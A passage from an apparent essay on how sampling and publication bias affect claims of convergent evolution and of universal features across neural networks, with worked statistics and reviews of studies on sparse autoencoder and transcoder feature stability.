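If researchers report exceptions only 5% of the time, the chance that three exceptions all go unreported is 0.95^3, or 86%. A reader could not rule out even 58 exceptions at the usual 95% confidence level, because the chance that none would be reported is still just above 5%. If researchers also report 90% of matches, the 20 listed matches suggest a total of about 22, and the true share of matches could be as low as 22 of 80 cases, or 28%.

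If researchers instead report half of all exceptions, the chance that three exceptions all go unreported is one in eight, and the chance that five do is about 3%. A list of 20 matches with no recorded exception would then suggest that at least 80% of solvers have the structure, which is good evidence for a fairly strong claim. How much a list supports depends mostly on how likely researchers were to report any exception they found.

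### What a clean sample supports

A random sample avoids the problem because it gives matches and exceptions the same chance of being included. Suppose a researcher draws 20 independent solvers at random from all solvers and finds the structure in every one. If the true share of exceptions were 14%, the chance of drawing 20 matches in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. So the sample rules out exception rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, a random sample of n solvers with no exceptions rules out exception rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

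| Independent solvers, all with the structure | Highest exception rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures are for independent solvers. Fifty related solvers in five groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, provide about as much information as six independent ones. A sample of fifty with no exceptions would then rule out only exception rates above about 39%, rather than those above 6%.

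By the same arithmetic, a rough rate establishes little about vision networks. Even if Olah and colleagues had examined ten randomly chosen models, which they did not claim to have done, as many as a quarter of vision models could lack curve detectors.

No sample, however large, can establish that a structure is strictly necessary for a task, so defending that claim requires an argument, for example from physics or mathematics, that the alternatives can't work. A single exception still refutes the claim, however biased the record is, if researchers verify that the solver performs the task to a standard set in advance and lacks the structure. The absence of a structure is hard to verify in a neural network, because a network with no single neuron that detects curves may still represent curves as a direction across many neurons.

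A few exceptions do not refute graded necessity, the claim that nearly all solvers have the structure. One example is the title of a study of plant-eating fish, *There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish, but it usually takes a lot of guts*. One plant-eating fish with a short gut would not refute "usually", but the word implies a rate, which only a count of plant-eating lineages could establish.

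The two claims call for different searches. To test strict necessity, a researcher should look where exceptions seem most likely, such as in unusual lineages, or try to create one by training a network with a penalty on the structure. An exception found this way counts as much against the strict claim as any other, but it provides almost no evidence about the graded claim. Because the researcher went looking for it, adding it to the count would make exceptions seem more common than they are.

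### Matches that arise by chance

So far, each match has counted as a case where the task may have led to the structure, but lineages can also end up alike by chance. In *Is convergence surprising?*, the biologist C. Tristan Stayton tested how often this happens by simulating evolution as Brownian motion, in which each measurement of a lineage drifts up or down at random, with no preferred value. He ran the simulation on randomly generated family trees of different sizes and shapes, with different numbers of measurements, and compared the results with measurements of real lizard skulls, which include a known convergence among plant-eating lizards. Random evolution could produce as much convergence as the real data contained.

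In a 2015 review, *What does convergent evolution mean?*, Stayton warned that long lists of convergences don't show that convergence is everywhere in the history of life unless someone has compared them with a null model, a calculation of what would happen without the process of interest. He also objected to definitions of convergence that include its cause, because a biologist who uses one may record a similarity and assume without checking that selection produced it.

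Chance matches are more common when researchers measure fewer traits. If they measure only body length, lineages can only get longer or shorter, so they will often end up with similar lengths. If they measure twenty unrelated traits, two lineages are much less likely to match on all of them by chance. A match across many traits is therefore stronger evidence than a match on a few, though it is also rarer.

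Ingram and Mahler (2013), in *SURFACE*, turned the idea of a chance baseline into a test. They criticise studies that choose the convergent species in advance, because the researchers may leave out species that fit none of the types, which exaggerates how tightly the rest cluster. Their method instead uses a family tree and measurements of every species on it. It starts with a model in which the whole group evolves towards one set of ideal measurements, then adds a new ideal to one branch at a time for as long as the improved fit justifies the extra complexity. It then tries merging these ideals in pairs, and counts separate branches that end up sharing one as convergent.

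Ingram and Mahler found that this procedure often identifies convergence in simulated data that contain none. They therefore recommend running it on many data sets simulated without convergence, to see how often chance alone produces as many cases as the real species show. The choice of null model matters here too. Pure random drift may produce few shifts to a new ideal, which leaves little to merge, so the baseline will be too low and real convergence will look more impressive than it is. To avoid this, they offer a second null model in which lineages shift to new ideals, but not to shared ones.

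Comparing counts with a baseline can also correct an impression about where convergence happens. Anoles are famous for their island species, but *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* covers 174 mainland species as well as 162 from the islands. It reports 23 convergences, of which 6 were between mainland lineages, 6 between island lineages, and 11 between one of each. If a lineage is equally likely to be from either place, a quarter of the pairs should be mainland only, a quarter island only and half mixed, or 5.75, 5.75 and 11.5 of the 23. So convergence was no more concentrated on the islands than chance would predict. This doesn't show that the matches themselves were accidents, because the baseline only concerns where they occurred.

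A structure may also be common among lineages that never faced the task. Zelditch et al. (2017), in *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape*, studied jaw shape in the squirrel family and found that species rarely converged in both shape and diet. Those that did typically had demanding diets and limited body sizes. Similar jaws without similar ecology were as common between species in different dietary classes as between species in the same one. A catalogue of similar squirrel jaws would therefore be poor evidence that a diet leads to a particular jaw, unless it also showed how often that jaw appears with other diets.

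Conclusions drawn from extreme forms need particular caution. *Challenges and advances in measuring phenotypic convergence* reports that every convergence measure tested was affected by how unusual the species were, and that the measures often rated outliers as more strongly convergent. People also tend to notice striking forms such as sabre teeth, so these forms can be both more likely to be catalogued and more likely to be rated strongly convergent.

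*The morphological state space revisited* (Hoyal Cuthill, 2015) examined repeated evolution of the same character state in ten published data sets. Even repetition well above a chance baseline doesn't show that there are few workable designs, because states also repeat when a descendant can't move far from its ancestor. Related lineages then repeatedly evolve the same few nearby states, while many others remain out of reach.

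Comparisons between networks need a chance baseline for the simpler reason that networks contain so many parts. Suppose a researcher records one neuron's responses to 100 images, then searches another network for the neuron whose responses correlate with it best. If the second network has 10,000 neurons and all of them respond at random, the best correlation will still be about 0.37, although a typical one will be less than 0.1. With 10,000 images, the best accidental correlation falls to about 0.04. So a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance or a strong sign of a shared feature, depending on how many images and neurons are compared.

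## How the biological catalogues were compiled, and what they leave out

The way cases enter the literature affects how much more likely biologists are to record a match than an exception. Usually someone notices that species in separate groups look alike, uses a family tree to show that the resemblance evolved separately, and publishes the finding as convergence. Anyone compiling a list can then search for that word and add the case.

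Worm snails, which live fixed in one place and filter their food from the water, are a recent example. Many snails can close their shells with a lid, the operculum, but *Replacing mechanical protection with colorful faces* (2023) shows that two groups of worm snails lost theirs independently. Showing this required a detailed family tree, because without one a biologist could easily assume that all the lidless species inherited the loss from one ancestor. The researchers expect further studies to reveal more examples and allow an estimate of how often convergence occurs. But that estimate also requires a count of the similar snails that kept their lids.

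Exceptions to convergence are much harder to find. A biologist who studies how the aye-aye feeds has no reason to use the same vocabulary as one who studies woodpeckers, so a single search term is unlikely to bring up both papers. A compiler would have to know already that both animals dig grubs out of wood. Some biologists use the phrase "many-to-one mapping" when different structures do the same job, but it is a specialist's term. Lineages that faced a task and evolved no adaptation for it are harder still to find, because biologists rarely publish papers about traits an animal lacks.

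Speed and Arbuckle admire McGhee's book but use it to illustrate an approach driven by examples. They want biologists to measure how frequent and how strong convergence is instead. They also warn against comparing raw counts, because a group with more species or a longer history has had more opportunities to converge. If biologists know of ten origins of a trait in a group of 10,000 species and two in a group of 500, the smaller group has four times as many known origins per species.

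Some methods of building family trees also hide convergence. Maximum parsimony, an older method, chooses the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. A trait shared by two species requires one change if they inherited it from a common ancestor and two if each evolved it separately, so the method treats shared traits as inherited unless other traits outweigh them. Speed and Arbuckle point out that measuring convergence on such a tree gives a biased answer, because the method minimizes convergence by design. Biologists now build most large trees in other ways.

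### A survey of the published cases

In *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Ord and Summers (2015) systematically surveyed the literature to find out whether natural selection can override a lineage's history. If history matters a great deal, distant relatives should evolve similar adaptations less often than close ones.

They searched Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for papers from 2003 to 2012 in evolutionary biology and ecology, excluding plant sciences. Their search terms were "converg\* evolution", "parallel evolution", "homoplas\*", "functional\* redundan\*" and "many-to-one", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Homoplasy is any similarity that species did not inherit from a common ancestor, and functional redundancy here means that different traits achieve the same result.

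The search returned 2,602 articles. Ord and Summers discarded reviews, conference abstracts, opinion pieces and book chapters, then read the titles and abstracts of the rest and kept 96 papers, under 4% of the total. Each case had to involve living animals whose traits served the same function, had evolved separately and were probably the product of selection. They added two papers from 2013, 14 cases from a survey of gene reuse by Conte and colleagues, and some examples sent by two experts on functional redundancy.

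Fish supplied 23% of the examples, and insects and mammals 17% each. Insects have about a million named species and mammals only about six thousand, so mammals are overrepresented relative to their number of species. This is more likely because biologists study mammals more closely than because mammals converge more readily. Body form accounted for 53% of the examples, behaviour for 22%, physiology for 18%, and life history, such as breeding age, for 7%. Biologists attributed 48% of the cases to similar habitats, 21% to similar food, 18% to similar predators and under 10% to sexual selection.

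Ord and Summers then grouped the cases by how long ago the lineages had last shared an ancestor, in steps of 20 million years. They counted each species group once in any analysis, so that well-studied animals such as anoles would not dominate. The number of reports fell as the distance between the lineages grew, but the decline varied by category. In the table, "parallel" means the lineages used the same genetic mechanism.

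| Category | How reports changed with evolutionary distance |
|---|---|
| Parallel | Weak fall, possibly none |
| Convergent, with a similar trait but no known shared mechanism | Clear fall |
| Functionally redundant | Frequent among both close and distant relatives |
| Body form | Steep fall |
| Behaviour and physiology | Much weaker fall |

The fall in reports of convergence with evolutionary distance is more striking than it looks. Any large family tree contains many more distant pairs of species than close ones, so if history made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives. Ord and Summers calculated the expected pattern from a tree of 5,020 mammals and another of 4,162 lizards and snakes. Convergence in body form between mammals that had separated within the last 10 million years was almost 80 times as common in the literature as expected. For physiology, reports were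 much closer to the expected frequency. Ord and Summers concluded that Gould was generally right about long stretches of time, though selection can partly overcome history.

They treated any time step with no reports as missing data rather than as a zero, which probably makes the decline look too gradual. As with the empty weeks at Lewis's road junction, leaving out the zeros inflates the average. The empty steps are probably those for distant relatives, so reports of convergence between distant relatives look more common than they are.

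Different solutions to the same problem made up less than 20% of the papers, even though Ord and Summers searched more than ten years back to find them. They doubt that this share reflects nature, and their methods may have lowered it. Many papers did not distinguish different solutions from similar ones, and Ord and Summers classed a case as convergent unless the paper clearly described a difference. They note that they would have classed longer legs in two anoles as convergent even if different bones had lengthened.

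The figure also can't be used to estimate how often lineages find another solution. Even if it were exactly 20%, similar solutions would outnumber different ones four to one. By the odds formula, an even split in nature would produce that ratio if biologists were four times as likely to report similar solutions as different ones.

### Whether research bias explains the pattern

Ord and Summers consider whether reported cases of convergence become rarer with evolutionary distance because of where biologists look. Most biologists specialise in one group of animals, so they might notice only the most striking similarities between very different groups, such as the beaks of turtles and birds. Older studies may have favoured distant relatives, because it was easier to be sure that their similarities evolved separately. Better family trees could then have shifted attention to close relatives, but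 Ord and Summers think this unlikely because the same advances also made very broad comparisons possible. They accept that if many distant cases remain unreported, they have overestimated the effect of evolutionary history.

Ord and Summers mainly argue that publication bias should affect every category alike, in which case body form, behaviour and physiology would all show the same fall with distance. They don't, so Ord and Summers believe their results broadly reflect nature.

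This argument doesn't work, because even a bias that is identical in every category would leave differences between categories intact. In the invented figures below, "close" and "distant" describe how closely related the converging lineages are.

| | True close cases per distant case | How much likelier biologists are to report a close case | Published close cases per distant case |
|---|---|---|---|
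| **Same bias in both** | | | |
| Body form | 4 | 5 times | 20 |
| Physiology | 1 | 5 times | 5 |
| **Different bias in each** | | | |
| Body form | 1 | 20 times | 20 |
| Physiology | 1 | 5 times | 5 |

In the upper half, biologists are equally biased about both kinds of trait, yet the published patterns differ. The bias causes all of the fall for physiology. In the lower half, history has no effect on either kind of trait, but the published figures are the same as in the upper half. So the contrast between body form and physiology reflects nature only if the bias was the same for both, and even then, bias could have caused the overall fall.

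There are good reasons to think the bias differed between categories. Ord and Summers say that the literature overrepresents body form and underrepresents functional redundancy, so they accept that a case's chance of being reported depends on its category. They also raise the possibility that specialists in body form apply stricter standards of similarity or concentrate on close relatives, but set it aside because they know of no reason to believe it.

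The cases Ord and Summers added were also spread unevenly across the categories. Of the 96 papers, 87 did not examine genetics, so at most nine could have shown that lineages used the same genetic mechanism. The survey by Conte and colleagues added 11 more, so it probably supplied over half of the parallel cases. The experts' suggestions went into the functionally redundant category. Reports fell least with distance in these two categories. They fell clearly in the convergent category, which came mostly from the keyword search. Ord and Summers published their data with the paper, so anyone could remove the added cases and check whether the contrast between categories remains.

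Some evidence that convergence declines as lineages diverge doesn't depend on which resemblances biologists happen to notice. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory evolution studies, 14 of which moved populations with different histories into the same environment. Researchers in such experiments follow every population, whether or not it converges. Blount and colleagues tentatively conclude that selection is less able to produce convergence the longer the populations have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed. They chose the studies for variety rather than at random.

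Theory also gives a reason to expect the fall. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) explains that distant relatives start from more different bodies, and chance mutations push them further apart. So distant relatives probably do converge less often, but the 80-fold figure is likely to greatly overestimate the effect of history. A tree of 5,020 mammals contains about 12.6 million pairs of species. An expert on one genus of mice may compare every pair within it, but nobody has compared more than a tiny fraction of the distant pairs.

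Ord and Summers suggest a better design, in which researchers measure how similar species are and test whether similarity declines with distance. This would not depend on counting reports, but researchers would still have to choose the species without regard to how alike they look.

### Lists of one-offs

Blount and colleagues point out that one could just as easily list living things with no counterpart elsewhere. Their list includes the platypus, chameleons, kiwis, elephants, octopuses, hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with only two leaves. They call the evidence unsatisfactory for quantitative conclusions because it consists of a list of cases where convergence occurred and another of cases where it didn't.

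Dividing the number of listed convergences by the total number of listed convergences and one-offs doesn't give the rate of convergence, because the length of each list depends on how hard someone has worked on it. Conway Morris and McGhee filled whole books with convergences, while Blount and colleagues listed seven one-offs to make a point. If someone spent ten years collecting one-offs, the apparent rate of convergence would drop, although nothing in nature would have changed.

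The lists also count different things. The octopus is a one-off as a whole animal, but its camera-type eye is not. Using the same unit for both lists would help, but they still wouldn't record how many lineages had a use for each trait. An elephant's trunk may be a one-off because few other animals had a use for one, or because many did and evolved something else.

Blount and colleagues also use New Zealand to answer the claim that life on an Earth-like planet would look much like ours. New Zealand has no native land mammals apart from bats, and its wildlife included kiwis, moas, flightless wrens, a flightless parrot and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground. The example is a good answer to the idea that the same set of animals must always appear. As evidence of how often convergence happens, it has the same weakness as the lists, because Blount and colleagues chose New Zealand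 knowing how odd its wildlife was. Someone who wanted the opposite answer could choose Australia, where marsupials evolved to closely resemble moles and, in the case of the extinct thylacine, wolves.

Some biologists still draw conclusions about frequency from lists of this kind. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) suggests that convergent evolution is "a dominant process" because the same innovations have appeared repeatedly, though it treats a few momentous innovations as having happened only once. Convergence may be dominant, but that is a claim about a proportion, which a list of convergent cases can't establish on its own.

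### Old innovations that look unique

Lists can also make convergence look rarer than it is. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) argued that many innovations seem to have evolved only once because evidence of their other origins has disappeared. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved more than once. Live Science lists eyes, ears, multicellular bodies and venom injection among the repeated innovations.

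Vermeij found that the supposedly unique innovations were significantly older than the first appearances of the repeated ones. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones, apart from language, were more than half a billion years old, though feathers and turtle shells, also on the list, are much younger.

One would expect the opposite if every innovation had the same small chance of evolving again in each million years. An innovation that first appeared two billion years ago has had ten times as long to recur as one that appeared 200 million years ago, so it should be less likely to look unique. Vermeij attributes the pattern to extinct lineages and gaps in the fossil record, which make a second origin harder to detect the longer ago it happened.

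A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an innovation evolved five times, and each origin has the same independent chance s of leaving a trace, either as living descendants or as recognisable fossils. Among innovations that left at least one trace, the share that appear to have evolved exactly once is

5s(1 − s)^4 / [1 − (1 − s)^5].

| Chance that an origin leaves a trace | Share of five-time innovations that look unique |
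|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 2% | 96% |

It's hard to know which row applies. Erwin (2008) estimates that living plants and animals make up at most 1–2% of the species that have existed in the past 600 million years. But a useful innovation usually spreads to many species, and its origin stays visible if any of them survives, so the chance that an origin is still visible could be much higher than 2%. On the other hand, many of Vermeij's unique innovations are older than 600 million years, and some, like the genetic code, don't fossilise.

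Vermeij is right that an old innovation's apparent uniqueness is poor evidence that it was unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the innovation evolved repeatedly either. If one origin in ten leaves a trace, then among innovations that left any trace, one that evolved five times will look unique 80% of the time, and one that evolved once will always look unique. Seeing a single origin therefore favours one origin over five by only 1.25 to 1. Old innovations are almost useless as evidence for either side, so the case that convergence has always been frequent has to rest on the assumption that early evolution worked much as later evolution did.

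There are other reasons why old innovations might look unique. All known life inherited essentially the same genetic code, so no living lineage is left that could evolve one from scratch. An early success can also prevent later ones. Phototrophy, the ability to use light as a source of energy, evolved twice by very different routes early in the history of life. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues that organisms using these two systems then filled the available niches so fully that no newcomer could compete. On this view, phototrophy could be easy to evolve despite its few origins, even if no lineages that evolved it have been lost.

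*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) notes that biologists generally interpret one-off innovations as improbable, and explores alternative explanations. These are difficult to distinguish in the fossil record, because a lineage that vanished without trace looks the same as one that never evolved the innovation. But they affect a count differently. If Vermeij is right, the lists of repeated innovations are too short. If early arrivals blocked the others, the lists may be accurate, but the blocked lineages don't belong in the denominator, for the same reason Wong gives about niches that are already full.

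Vermeij later returned to the subject with Tracy Thomson in a survey of the mollusc fossil record. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that they identified 96 unique traits, such as the coiled shell and the radula, a set of tiny tooth-like structures for feeding. Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years of mollusc history and 50 in the following 444 million. The rate fell from about one new trait every 2 million years to about one every 9 million, even though the number of mollusc species grew.

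Unique traits appear early in both the survey and the 2006 comparison, but Vermeij now interprets the pattern differently. In 2006 he argued that old innovations look unique because evidence of the repeats is missing. In describing the mollusc results, he says that the earliest events are unique and later ones are repeated, which makes evolution more predictable with time. Both explanations could be partly true, but if missing evidence accounts for the early uniqueness, the same data can't also show that evolution became more repetitive.

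The release is also unclear about what "unique" means, because Vermeij says that many of the 96 traits evolved again and again. The total may therefore be closer to a count of new traits than of traits that evolved only once.

Part of the early peak could also arise because people notice older traits more easily. A trait that evolved 500 million years ago may now characterise thousands of species and appear in every textbook, while one that evolved ten million years ago may occur in a handful of species that only a specialist would recognise. Extinction has the opposite effect, because the new traits of early lineages that died out without trace can't be counted. Vermeij acknowledges this when he says that the traits were successful when they evolved, since we wouldn't see them otherwise. The survey did not count the lineages that lacked each trait, so it can't be used to estimate the chance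 that a mollusc lineage would evolve one.

### Publication bias across ecology and evolution

Researchers have measured publication bias more directly in the wider field. In *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2023) re-examined 87 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. The meta-analyses came from a database of papers chosen at random from the 31 journals in the field that published the most meta-analyses, so the sample is more representative than most collections of biological results.

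If journals prefer statistically significant results, small studies will mostly be published when they happen to find a large effect, because they can't reach significance otherwise. The published small studies will then report larger effects than the large ones. Yang and colleagues found clear signs of this in 15 of the 87 meta-analyses (17%). In 13 (15%), the reported effect shrank over the years, as one would expect if the largest effects were published first. Tests on a single meta-analysis often miss such patterns, but the researchers found both across the field when they pooled all 87.

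Yang and colleagues then estimated what each meta-analysis would have found without these biases. Of 50 average effects that were statistically significant, 33 stopped being so after the correction. The typical study had only a 15% chance of detecting the corrected effect. Some of the 33 effects may still be real, because the correction also makes each estimate less precise, which alone can make a real effect lose significance. They add that their corrected estimates may still be too high or too low. Similar surveys found signs of small studies reporting larger effects in 7–18% of meta-analyses in medicine and 13–25% in psychology, so ecology and evolution do not look unusually bad.

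These results concern effect sizes, which most entries in a catalogue of convergence don't have. A paper that reports two separate losses of a snail's lid, for example, describes events and gives no effect size for the method of Yang and colleagues to analyse. They also studied which results get published after a study is done, whereas the exceptions missing from the catalogues are mostly missing because nobody set out to compare the species.

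Yang and colleagues' findings apply more directly to studies that test statistically whether species in similar habitats have similar traits. These studies produce effect sizes, and their results can fail to reach significance, so the published ones probably overstate how closely species converge. Yang and colleagues did not analyse these studies separately, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

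## How universal features in neural networks come to be reported

Unlike biologists, researchers who compare neural networks can train as many networks as they can afford and record every neuron in each one, so they need not miss any exceptions to a proposed universal feature. Even so, many of the best-known universal features were first reported in the same way as convergences, starting with a case that someone found striking.

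Researchers usually work out what a feature does in one network and then look for it in others. Olah and colleagues did this with curve detectors, and researchers have since done the same with language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists several features and circuits found again this way. One is the induction head, a component that looks back to the last time the current token appeared and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

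Each step of this route can lose cases. Researchers can only search for features they can describe, so they never look for a feature that nobody understood in the first network. A successful search is easy to report. If the search fails, the feature may be absent, but the researcher may also have looked in the wrong layer, or the second network may spread the feature over many neurons. A failure with so many possible explanations is hard to publish. The resulting list contains features that are both recognisable and repeated, and a reader can't tell how many searches failed.

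### Why a best match proves little

A computer can match neurons between networks without a person having to recognise what they detect. For each neuron in one network, it calculates the correlation with every neuron in another and keeps the highest. This always returns a match, even for a neuron with no real counterpart. With few images and many neurons, the highest correlation can be large by chance alone.

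More data removes chance correlations, but two networks that read the same text will also have correlated neurons for trivial reasons. For example, many neurons in both might respond more strongly near the start of a document. A study therefore needs a baseline for how good the best match would be if a neuron had no real counterpart, and a threshold for how far above that baseline a match must be to count.

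A claim of universality also needs a denominator. One can measure the share of networks that contain a particular feature, such as a curve detector, or the share of a network's features that have a counterpart in another network. To calculate the second share, one counts features the way one counts forms in Wong's coin tosses, and the result can be tiny even if the first share is 100%. For example, curve detectors could appear in every vision network while 99 in 100 of the other features appear in only one. Reports that start from a known feature give evidence about the first share, while the studies that counted everything mostly measure the second.

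### Neurons that recur between language models

Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, at each of two sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed. They varied only the seed because that is probably the smallest change one can make, so the result should be a rough upper limit on how much would survive a larger change.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT2 trained from different random seeds and compared each neuron in the first copy with every neuron in the other four. It took the neuron's best correlation in each of the four copies and averaged them. For a baseline, it replaced the neurons in each layer with an equal number of random mixtures of those neurons and repeated the search. This baseline shows how well a neuron would match if individual neurons were no more special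 than any other combination of them. A neuron counted as universal if its average best correlation beat the baseline by more than 0.5, so a neuron with an average of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.35 would not count.

In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in the small version of GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled, and a lower one would have admitted more neurons. For the neurons that passed, the best correlation in the most similar copy was on average only about 0.1 higher than in the least similar one, so they did not pass because of a single lucky comparison.

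The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to tokens beginning with a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. This matters for the older reports because it suggests that researchers who search only for recognisable features will find that they recur unusually often. Suppose that 80% of the universal neurons in the medium model were recognisable, and only 5% of the others were. A researcher who studied every recognisable neuron would study 5,855, of which 1,002 (17%) would be universal. That is thirteen times the true share, even if the researcher reported every neuron that was not universal.

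Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so two networks could represent the same property of the text without either having a neuron specific to it. A count of matching neurons would also miss that property.

### Counting features in a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are a response to this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It has a large dictionary of features, and it must rebuild each activation by adding up a few of them. Its encoder decides how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes. If the model's activation is h, the autoencoder approximates it as

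h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a feature's direction, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the z values are zero for any given token. Many researchers hoped that this would reveal the true list of features that a model uses.

If a model had a single list of features to discover, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of one dictionary one-to-one with those of the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They did the pairing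 separately for the encoders and the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. They calculated the shared fraction out of all the features in the dictionary.

Of 32,768 features trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 features trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B. The threshold is well above the similarity expected by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. The exact method of pairing features made little difference.

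Forced matches can be misleading for features that have no close counterpart. One feature in the first autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, a description that an automatic scoring system rated as accurate. The algorithm paired this feature with one for single characters inside longer words, with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur much more often than others, and the 42% average hides this difference.

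Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Each feature therefore has its own repeatability rate, out of a known number of runs.

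The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a single comparison would find about three quarters of the features on average. But many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is much higher than the shares in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, although the models and dictionary sizes also differed. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to strict one-to-one pairing, they got almost the same set of matches, so the pairing method doesn't explain the gap.

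They also tested how much the unstable features matter. To compare fairly, they removed four unstable features for every stable one, because stable features are active more than twice as often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions. On this evidence, counting every feature equally understates how much of the autoencoder's useful work is repeatable.

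Automatic descriptions of the features also support the worry about recognisable cases. The descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more autoencoders had better descriptions on average, although many features that appeared in only one also had good descriptions. Someone who picks a feature because it makes sense is therefore picking one that is likely to recur.

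### What happens as the dictionary grows

The share of features that match between seeds changes considerably with dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They matched decoder directions one to one between two seeds, with a threshold of 0.7, and calculated the share out of the whole dictionary.

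| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share fell by more than a third, but the number of matched features grew 38-fold. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Paulo and Belrose had concluded from the falling share that autoencoders diverge as they grow. Both descriptions fit the table, and the disagreement is about what the extra features are. The count is the better guide if they are rare but real features that each run samples differently, while the falling share is a reason for concern if they are artefacts of training.

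The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all on the model Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. An autoencoder can therefore do well on reconstruction, the usual test, even when most of its features depend on the training run.

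An autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model and rebuilds them. A related tool, the transcoder, takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts that layer's output. Both use a large dictionary of rarely active features. Researchers use the transcoder as a readable substitute for the layer, so that they can trace how one feature leads to another.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in random seed on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The last column below gives the share of all feature firings that came from stable features.

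| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Share of the dictionary | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

Increasing the transcoder's size from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 stable ones. Many of the stable features were copies of single neurons. The layer has 10,240 neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count each one twice because its positive and negative outputs can mean different things. The total of 20,480 is close to the number of stable features, but this is partly a coincidence. Just under half of the stable features matched a neuron in the million-feature transcoder, compared with more than three-quarters in the smallest one.

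The plateau also depends on the transcoder's training method. The figures in the table come from TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold for becoming active. At 262,000 features, the JumpReLU version had 67,000 stable features, of which at most 13,000 could be copies of neurons. They do not explain the rest. So stable features are mostly copies of neurons in some transcoders but not in others.

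Some of the difference between training methods comes from features that never activate. When the researchers ran TopK in the software they had used for JumpReLU, 28,000 of the dictionary's 262,000 features were stable, or 11%. Only 83,000 features were active in a sample of about 200,000 tokens. If all the stable features were among these, 34% of the active features were stable. The same calculation gives 33% for JumpReLU, which had 202,000 active features, and 8% for the TopK transcoders in the table, which had almost no inactive features. Deciding whether to count inactive features is like deciding whether to count lineages that never faced a task.

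### Shared structure that matching misses

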